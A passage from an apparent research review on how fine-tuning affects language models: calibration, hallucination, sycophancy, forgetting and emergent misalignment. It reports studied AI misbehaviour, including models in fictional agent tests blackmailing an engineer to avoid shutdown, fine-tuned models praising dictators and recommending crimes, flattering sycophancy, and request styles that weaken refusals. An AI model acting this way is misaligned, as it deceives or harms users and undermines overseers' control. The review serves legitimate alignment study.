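Models that have had only SFT give a cleaner comparison. Researchers can also train copies of one model by different methods. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) did this with SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, using the same mixture of reasoning problems for each. However, it started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it compares the effects of further training on a model that had already been post-trained.

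### Less variety

Survey researchers sometimes use language models in place of human respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, ask a question, and treat the reply as one draw from the answers such people would give. This works only if repeated replies vary as much as people's answers do. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that the replies vary far less. When GPT-4o was asked 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, 78% of its replies were 42. When told not to answer 42, it answered 37 about half the time.

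To measure such failures, Jang and colleagues used total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the model's probabilities and the target ones. GPT-4o returned heads in 85% of its coin flips, where a fair coin would give 50%, so its distance from the target was:

½ × (|0.85 − 0.50| + |0.15 − 0.50|) = 0.35

A perfect sampler would score 0, and a model that always returned heads would score 0.5. The largest possible distance is 1.

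When the prompt asked for A 70% of the time and B 30%, GPT-4o chose A every time, yet it could describe the distribution correctly. Over five target distributions, its average distance from the target was 0.52 when it produced one sample per call and 0.03 when it described the whole distribution. Results on real surveys are better evidence, because here the prompt had already stated the target and the model had to do little more than repeat it. For 100 opinion questions, GPT-4o's direct estimate of how Americans had answered was on average 0.22 from the true result, compared with 0.46 for the pooled answers of 100 simulated respondents.

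GPT-4o has no public base model, so Jang and colleagues used smaller open models to study the effect of tuning. The table shows the average distance over five targets:

| Model | Base | Instruct | Gap | Training after the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | SFT and preference training |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.26 | SFT only, according to public descriptions |
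| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.34 | Several stages, including DPO |

The base models were also unreliable samplers, and Llama got better at the 70/30 target after tuning. But the average got worse in all three families, including Mistral, which suggests that SFT alone can cause the problem. The OLMo 2 checkpoints support this. The distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning, so SFT accounts for about 40% of the total increase.

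Jang and colleagues also added the SFT update gradually. They took the difference between the SFT model's weights and the base model's, and added a fraction α of it to the base model:

weights(α) = base + α × (SFT − base)

Here α scales the weight update from fine-tuning, so α = 0 gives the base model and α = 1 gives the SFT model. The distance rose from 0.236 at α = 0 to 0.317 at α = 1, and to 0.410 at α = 1.25, which exaggerates the update. The chat template can't explain the change, because the prompt was held fixed and only the weights differed. The same test on Qwen2.5 gave 0.198, 0.459 and 0.519, but that update includes the later stages of post-training. More training does not always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued pre-training on trillions of tokens without instructions, sampled slightly better than its base model.

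For longer responses, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, which is the effective number of tokens that a model is choosing between at each step. If H is the entropy of the response, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and N is its length in tokens, the branching factor is:

B = e^(H/N)

A model that always chooses among four equally likely tokens has a branching factor of 4. If it has two options at each step, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, its branching factor is 1.38.

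Across Llama 2 and Llama 3, the branching factor was typically two to five times lower in the instruct model than in the base model. At the start of a response, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. These comparisons cover all of post-training, so Yang and colleagues measured OLMo 2 on story writing to separate the stages. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, at 25.6% against 14.9% for SFT. In another open series of checkpoints, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO then lowered it only to 2.17. SFT removes some of the variety, but how much depends on the model and the training recipe.

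A few stylistic words may be enough to narrow a base model's outputs. Yang and colleagues had the base version of Llama 3 70B write responses, but whenever its most probable token had a low probability, Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word instead. Most of these words came early in the response, and the branching factor fell. The researchers conclude that base models already contain predictable ways of continuing, and that tuning steers them towards these continuations through openings such as "Sure". However, the experiment replaces the base model's choices where it is least certain, so some of the fall may come from removing those choices rather than from the new words' effect on later text.

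Less variety can help a user who wants one correct answer, though not one who wants ten different story ideas. When Yang and colleagues made sampling more random, the base version of Llama 3 70B's score on science and mathematics questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the instruct version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then answers another 100 with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps are 20 and 0 percentage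 points, so the expected calibration error is 10 points.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six pairs of base and instruct models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. With the same plain prompt, the average calibration error was about 6 points for the base models and 19 for the instruct models. Adding the chat template raised the instruct models' error to 22. Accuracy also improved, by 3.7 points from tuning and 1.1 from the template. The error with the template varied widely between models, and was 11 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 42 for Gemma 3 4B. All of these comparisons combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning with those of later training stages.

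There is a theoretical reason to expect preference training and reinforcement learning to do more harm than SFT. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, start from the loss used in pre-training. Suppose a model gives its answers a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Counting each answer as simply right or wrong, its average loss is:

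−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696

Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training should therefore remove the overconfidence, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. SFT uses the same loss, so the argument also applies to it, at least for questions like those in the training data. DPO and reinforcement learning have different objectives, which do not penalise overconfidence in this way.

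Nakkiran and colleagues tested the calibration of three versions of Mistral 7B. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. The base and SFT-only versions were fairly well calibrated, but the version with DPO was much worse.

Other studies find that SFT harms calibration. According to *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), full fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened calibration, and longer training made it worse, while LoRA did less damage. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that calibration on MMLU also worsened after SFT on the Tülu 3 data. But SFT on the task itself can improve calibration. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), it reduced calibration error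 to about 7 points on a common-sense test and 4 on content moderation, while reinforcement learning left most answers with confidence near 100%. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on the same tasks had an error of 3.4 points after SFT and 13.5 after reinforcement learning.

One explanation for these results is that calibration depends on how closely the SFT data resemble the later questions. General instruction data contain few multiple-choice questions like those in MMLU, so nothing in the training keeps the model's confidence on such questions accurate. Small data sets and many passes make calibration worse, because the model becomes nearly certain of responses it has memorised. Label smoothing reduces this overconfidence by assigning a little of the target probability to tokens other than the one in the example. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration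 Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that it reduced the calibration error for every model and data set tested, with little loss of accuracy.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed Tülu 3 8B through each stage on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%:

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
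|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that confident errors became almost 14 times as common. Much of this increase occurred because the model became confident about far more answers, both right and wrong. Its confident answers still became less reliable, as the share that were wrong roughly tripled. The exact figures are doubtful, however, because the paper's tables give 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the same base model on the same number of questions.

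### Answering without knowing

A model hallucinates when it states something false as though it were fact. SFT could encourage this. Suppose a training response gives the birthplace of an obscure painter, which the model did not learn in pre-training. The loss falls only if the model gives the town's name a higher probability. The model may memorise the town, but it may also learn to name a plausible place whenever someone asks for a birthplace.

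In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such examples using SFT alone. They took questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database, and checked which ones the base version of Google's PaLM 2-S could answer. They put each question into ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

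The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes, the unknown examples did little harm because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and test accuracy was lower. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

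K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and U is the corresponding share for unknown facts. If half the training set consists of unknown facts, the formula predicts a drop of about 4 points once the model has learned all of them. The observed drop was from 43.0% to 38.8%.

The damage extended to facts the model had known well. The next table shows the effect of training on a single category of fact:

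| Facts in the training set | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes | After 50 passes, on facts the base model always got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answered correctly | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes answered correctly | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Correct only in random samples | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

Training worked best on facts the model already sometimes got right, which suggests that SFT can make existing knowledge easier to use. Training on facts the model did not know also lowered accuracy on types of question that were not in the training set. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without relying on what it knew.

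When the model did not know the answers to half the training questions, replacing those answers with "I don't know" raised its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer from 43.0% to 61.8%. Training for longer also stopped reducing this accuracy. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions and declined some that it could have answered, so it got about 36% of all questions right, down from 43%.

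Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues offer a different explanation for the lost facts in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They repeated the earlier experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, again using only SFT. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training set contained only known facts.

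The researchers then taught the model facts about invented places. Some had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes reduced it by no more than 4. If the model were simply learning to guess, both should have done similar harm. With 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily as the names became more realistic, from 2.1 points for pure codes to 10.3 for the most realistic names.

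Kaplan and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar facts. In their simplified account, the network represents each place as a list of numbers, k, and learning a new fact changes the scores of answers about an old one by:

change = learning rate × answer term × (k_new · k_old)

The answer term depends on which countries are involved, and the dot product is large when the network represents the two places similarly. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore makes the model more likely to put Milan in Greece too. A random code has less in common with Milan, so learning its location does less harm.

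This is good evidence against guessing as the main cause of lost facts. It is weaker evidence about questions the model could never answer, because Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts it had known. There is some support for learned guessing on those questions. According to the review of earlier work in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions much as their training examples responded to questions the model couldn't answer. If those examples gave confident answers, the model tends to do the same.

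Later stages can also reward guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats Kalai and colleagues' 2025 point that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, so training or selecting a model for its score favours guessing over admitting ignorance.

### Agreeing with the user

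Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's stated view whether or not it is right. The best evidence on how supervised fine-tuning affects it comes from comparing Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM after instruction tuning on a large collection of FLAN-style tasks. Flan-PaLM had no preference training, so the comparison isolates the effect of supervised tuning. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues gave both models questions about politics, philosophy and language research, along with a short user biography that revealed the user's opinion. On average, the 8-billion-parameter model gave the user's preferred answer 26 percentage points more often after instruction tuning.

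The larger models were also more sycophantic before any tuning, so SFT is not the only cause. Wei and colleagues suggest that models rarely learn from instruction data to distinguish what a user wants done from what the user believes. They reduced sycophancy with further SFT on generated examples in which a claim's truth did not depend on the user's opinion of it. They left out claims the model could not already judge correctly, because it would have had to learn those answers at random. The result suggests that the choice of examples matters more than SFT itself.

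Preference training adds another cause, because people often like responses that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. In its reinforcement learning experiment, some forms of sycophancy increased during training, but the model was already sycophantic at the start. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company partly blamed a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

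A model can also be overconfident in its own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed instruct models the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how likely the answer was to be right. Confidence was 16 to 27 points higher, depending on how they asked, when the answer appeared as the model's own. This is compatible with the work on sycophancy, since the user only supplied the answer and did not argue for it. The result also suggests that pasting the model's answer into a new user message and asking about it there is an easy way to get a more realistic estimate. The models tested had completed all of post-training, so the role of SFT is unknown.

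### Forgetting

Supervised fine-tuning can damage skills that its examples do not exercise, as it did in Shi and colleagues' experiments with Llama 2. It can also make a model less safe, and even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken the model's refusals.

Reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal taught models new tasks by each method and found that, at similar levels of success, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Forgetting closely tracked how much training had changed the model's output probabilities on the new task. Reinforcement learning changes them less because it trains on responses that the model itself wrote, which already had a reasonable probability. An SFT example may use wording that the model would almost never produce, and those improbable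 tokens cause the largest updates.

If this is right, the source of the responses should matter more than the training method. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in a small artificial task, where they could construct the correct answers that required the least change in the model's probabilities. SFT on those answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Howard Chen and colleagues also concluded from experiments with Llama and Qwen models that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT mainly because it trained on the model's own responses.

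However, reinforcement learning does not always preserve old knowledge. Olmo 3 7B Instruct, for example, got worse at factual recall during that stage. InstructGPT's scores on several research tasks also fell during reinforcement learning until OpenAI mixed in some ordinary pre-training text.

Kaplan and colleagues compared ways to reduce the loss of facts during SFT. One is to update only the attention layers and freeze the rest. In their controlled experiment, this preserved 93% accuracy on known facts, compared with 78% when they updated everything, but the model learned almost none of the new facts. The other is self-distillation. They trained the model briefly on known facts, saved a frozen copy, and then continued with an extra term in the loss:

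total loss = usual loss + λ × (distance from the frozen copy's probabilities)

The number λ sets the strength of the second term. With this method the model learned nearly as many new facts and still scored 91% on the old ones, while LoRA and several ways of limiting changes to the weights reached only 78% to 84%. Limiting changes to the outputs evidently worked better than limiting changes to the weights, which agrees with the finding in *RL's Razor*.

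The methods also worked on ordinary instruction data, though the differences were smaller. Kaplan and colleagues tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 Alpaca examples:

| Training | AlpacaEval (judged quality) | Accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Standard SFT left factual accuracy only 2.5 points below the base model's, a much smaller drop than in the experiment designed to teach unknown facts. Accuracy had first risen to about 87% as the model learned to answer questions, so comparing only the first and last versions would miss most of the forgetting. Self-distillation kept most of that gain with no loss of judged quality, but it takes more computation because each training step must also run the frozen copy.

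## Effects on prompts unlike the training data

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that its training examples never mention. FLAN depended on this effect, since training on some tasks improved the model's performance on others. Later experiments found that training on a few thousand responses about one subject can make a model more or less harmful on quite different subjects. Most of these experiments applied further SFT to an instruct model.

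### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. It praised dictators, recommended crimes and expressed a wish to harm people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 preregistered questions. Betley's team had picked the eight because the answers were interesting, so the 6% figure is a better guide to how common the behaviour was.

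Copies trained on secure code did not behave this way. In a second control, the training responses contained nearly the same flawed code, but the user asked for it as material for a security course. The harmful answers then largely disappeared, so learning to write flawed code cannot be the whole cause.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, more so than training on insecure code, while training on the correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model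 trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but with code it appeared only when three quarters of the examples were insecure.

A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests changed about as much, so damage to safety training does not fully explain the effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the effect in the reasoning model o3-mini.

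Other models are often less susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the result in GPT-4o and tested 12 open models, each trained twice on insecure code and twice on secure code. They used 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this one with "end the friendship" after training on secure code and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly worse after insecure code in both runs. Three more models were worse in one run.

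However, Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and others in which models with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time after narrow training on data other than insecure code. Small models may just need data with a stronger effect than insecure code. In Nadaf's runs on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, copies trained on insecure code gave harmful answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time. Copies trained on the same code presented as material for a security course did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, although this control had removed the effect in GPT-4o.

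Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps, with no detectable misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the effect and kept at least 90% of the task performance. This precaution takes little effort, but a test that detects no harm may miss an early change. Wang and colleagues found a change in their models' activations when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment.

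The effect also seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment score of GPT-4o trained on insecure code to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked nearly as well. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model alternately on bad and good financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to realign it, and further bad advice had little effect. But the realignment looked more durable than it was because the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

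Controls that use the same prompts and similar responses are important. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists 41 data sets that reportedly cause emergent misalignment, and 30 of them pair each prompt with both a good and a bad answer.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken an instruct model's refusals, partly because of the data's style. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, separated the harmful subject of a request from wording that only sets the form of the answer, such as "create a list of". Of 36 instruct models, 32 complied more often when harmful requests included such wording. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 harmless examples that all asked for lists, or all asked for poems. The model became much more likely to comply with harmful requests in the same style. Mixing in examples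 without that style reduced the problem. Adding a small number of refusals in the matching style largely solved it and worked better than five other defences.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to associate a style with acceptable requests. Ordinary instruction tuning may also create this association. In the OLMo models, the phrases that most often got past refusals were also more common in the instruction data, although this is only a correlation.

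Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical account of how good behaviour decays and returns. Let q be the probability that the model gives an acceptable response. In the simplest case, where each response is a single token, one small step of SFT changes q in proportion to:

q × (1 − q) × [D − q × A + (1 − q) × B]

D measures how strongly the new data favour acceptable responses over unacceptable ones. A measures how little the acceptable responses vary. A is 1 if the model always refuses in the same way, and 0.1 if it divides its refusals equally among ten wordings. B is the same measure for unacceptable responses.

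Suppose that q is 0.9, B is 0.1 and the new data favour neither side, so D is zero. With a single way of refusing, the bracket is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. With ten, it is −0.08. Good behaviour declines in both cases, but about 11 times as fast when the refusals are all alike. This is because SFT moves the model's probabilities towards those in the new data, and a response that already has most of the probability can lose the most. By the same formula, SFT moves a strongly misaligned model back towards acceptable behaviour.

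The theory also predicts that a model will relearn good behaviour faster than it first learned it, because the earlier training still affects how the model divides probability among acceptable responses and among unacceptable ones, even after later training has made acceptable responses rarer. Huang and colleagues observed faster relearning in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and text sentiment, which fits the quick recovery of GPT-4o. However, the theory assumes that one example's effect on another stays fairly stable during training, which is more plausible for a short round of fine-tuning than for months of post-training.

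### Training that improved behaviour elsewhere

Good behaviour can spread in the same way, as Anthropic found when it tried to correct a fault in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, a model works as an agent with access to a company's email and can reach its goal or avoid shutdown by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it misbehaved across three such tests:

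| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with the AI acting properly | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The first attempt at training on dilemmas similar to the tests did little, although every example showed the right action. Responses that also gave good reasons worked much better. Training on the advice data then matched the best result with about 1/28 of the tokens, even though the model in those examples talks to a user instead of acting as an agent. It also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader set of automated audits. Training on dilemmas like the tests had lowered the rate of misbehaviour on the tests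 but not on those audits, so a developer relying on the tests would have trusted the model too much.

The comparison does not show that data unlike the test are better in themselves. Claude had rewritten each advice response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the advice data left misbehaviour at 19%, compared with 3% for test-like dilemmas with good reasons. Kutasov and colleagues describe no equivalent rewriting of the test-like responses, so response quality may account for much of the difference.

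Anthropic also trained models on documents instead of conversations. Some discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of both, followed by ordinary SFT, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Models learned the constitution's contents less well when the documents were converted into questions and answers. In a further experiment, the benefits of training on the documents persisted through a round of reinforcement learning. Anthropic did this research on its own models, and it covers a limited set of situations.

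Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on dilemmas like those used to test it and almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues think such training probably stops one kind of misbehaviour without removing its cause.

### The persona explanation

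Why should flawed code affect answers about dictators, or advice about a user's dilemma affect blackmail? Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, set out an explanation that they credit to several earlier writers. It has four steps:

1. Pre-training text has many authors and characters, so a model that predicts it well learns to continue text in the manner of many different personas.
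2. A response is evidence about who is speaking. Someone who slips a security flaw into a stranger's code is more likely than most people to be malicious or careless.
3. SFT raises the probability of the responses in its data. It can do this by making the personas who would write them more probable whenever the model answers as the assistant.
4. A persona has opinions and habits on many subjects, so the change appears in unrelated answers.

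An invented example shows how strong the evidence can be. Suppose that a model initially gives a helpful persona a probability of 99% and a malicious one 1%. The helpful persona would insert an unrequested flaw 1% of the time and the malicious one 50%. After one flawed response, the probability of the malicious persona is:

(0.01 × 0.50) / (0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 34%

After two such responses, the probability is 96%. If the user asks for flawed code to use in a course, both personas would supply it equally often, so the probability stays at 1%. Gradient descent does not perform this calculation exactly, but the example shows why changing the request could remove the effect in GPT-4o.

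Developers can use the same idea to prevent the problem. They add an explicit request for the bad behaviour to each training prompt, so that the response no longer suggests bad character. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a test on GPT-4.1-mini in which this method, called inoculation prompting, cut misalignment from about 20% to 3%, though targeted prompts could still bring much of it back. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had attached good behaviour to one particular character.

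Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by examining the model's activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text, then looked for features that became more active after the model was trained on bad advice. One, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents. Adding this feature to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the activations of misaligned models made them behave better. After reinforcement learning on wrong answers, the reasoning model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

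Features linked to helpfulness change in the opposite direction. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* described a feature most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn in the chat template. Training on bad advice suppressed this feature, and restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in every model tested. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar persona features in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

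Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped personas more broadly. They had three instruct models answer 240 questions in 275 roles, including consultant, bard and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then defined a direction:

Assistant axis = average activations as the default assistant − average activations in the other roles

The models' default behaviour lies near one end of an axis in their activations, close to roles such as evaluator and consultant. Pushing activations towards the other end made the models more likely to identify as someone else, and sometimes produced a mystical, theatrical style. Conversations with distressed users, or about the model's own nature, also moved activations away from the assistant end, and this shift predicted harmful or strange responses. Keeping activations within their normal range along the axis reduced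 such responses without reducing the models' abilities.

Lu and colleagues also tested the base version of one model, Gemma 2 27B, and found that the main directions separating roles were nearly identical in the base and instruct versions. This supports the first step of the argument. However, they gave the base model responses written by the instruct model, so the result shows that the base model can distinguish the roles but doesn't show that it would write as an assistant on its own.

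Nadaf's experiment is good evidence that such directions matter during training. He told an instruct model that the speaker of a fixed text was either reckless or careful, and identified the directions in which its activations differed. Removing these directions throughout training on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions made no difference. But removing the identified directions also stopped the model from learning the bad behaviour in the training data, so they may be necessary for learning that behaviour at all, and not just for spreading it to other prompts.

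### Closeness to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that a much simpler idea predicts most of the effect, namely that a model behaves worst on prompts that resemble its bad training data. They recorded the activations of six instruct models before any bad training and used them to measure how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt. After training on insecure code or bad advice, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. Over 12 combinations of model and data, the average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before training. They averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation for single prompts is probably weaker. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also reports that activations from before the tuning can predict which prompts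 will get misaligned answers after it.

The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. This is easier to explain by how closely the training data resembled the test questions, which look more like requests for advice. If the model were only inferring the character of whoever gives such answers, the format should have made little difference, since the same bad content should imply much the same character.

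They also found no single "misalignment direction" that works for every model. In a copy of Olmo 3.1 trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code increased them to 15.3%. The models may still share parts of the mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced the behaviour to particular attention heads, the units that make up attention layers. Three of the five most important heads were the same in every fine-tuned model it compared.

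Li and colleagues' last argument is that models told to act evil do not show the same pattern. On average, the harm in these models' answers had almost no correlation with distance (−0.08), but the correlation was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo. Olmo's correlation was nearly the same after training on insecure code (−0.65). The evidence against personas is therefore weaker than the average suggests.

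A prompt's distance from the training data helps predict where harmful answers will appear, but it does not explain why a model trained on flawed code should recommend crimes rather than give careless answers, or why asking for the same code for a course prevented this in GPT-4o. The persona account explains both. The two ideas can be combined if training makes a bad persona more probable mainly on prompts like those in the data. Li and colleagues' results rule out a complete change of character that affects every prompt equally, but Marks and colleagues' account does not require such a change.

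Some results fit neither explanation well. Nadaf measured how much the first training step on different data would raise the probability of misaligned answers. Insecure code had a slightly stronger effect than the same code written for a course, as the persona account predicts, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared. By a related measure, ordinary friendly conversations pushed the model further towards misaligned answers than insecure code did. Much of the early change may be a general by-product of updating weights that many behaviours share. Subliminal learning also fits badly, because any capable student should be able to pick up a persona inferred from the text, not only one with the same starting weights as its teacher.

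The persona account can also be hard to test. Marks and colleagues discuss a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 calculated that 3 + 5 = 8, replied that this was incorrect and then corrected itself. People rarely do this, but Marks and colleagues suggest that it was a failed attempt to portray a consistent character. If human-like behaviour supports the account and other behaviour counts as a failed portrayal, few observations can refute it. Predictions about the effect of a new data set, such as those behind inoculation prompting, are a fairer test.

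In Anthropic's *persona selection model*, Marks and colleagues do not claim that personas explain everything an assistant does. They ask whether post-training might give a model goals of its own, separate from any character it simulates, and whether longer post-training will make models less persona-like. Much of the evidence comes from short fine-tuning runs on models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, so it is weak evidence about models that have gone through far more reinforcement learning.

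## Does tuning only bring out what pre-training taught?

According to the persona account, a model learns many characters in pre-training, and fine-tuning makes some of them more likely. The superficial alignment hypothesis is a similar claim about a model's knowledge and abilities. "Alignment" here means turning a base model into a useful assistant. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model can already write jokes, quizzes and helpful answers, and tuning makes it choose the helpful answers.

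Supporters of the hypothesis point out that a base model can become a good assistant after training on a few examples, after changing a few of its weights, or with only a well-written prompt. None of these seems to hold enough information to teach a model history or arithmetic, so the model must have learned them earlier. Whether this argument works depends on what counts as "good" in each experiment and on whether a small addition can still teach something new.

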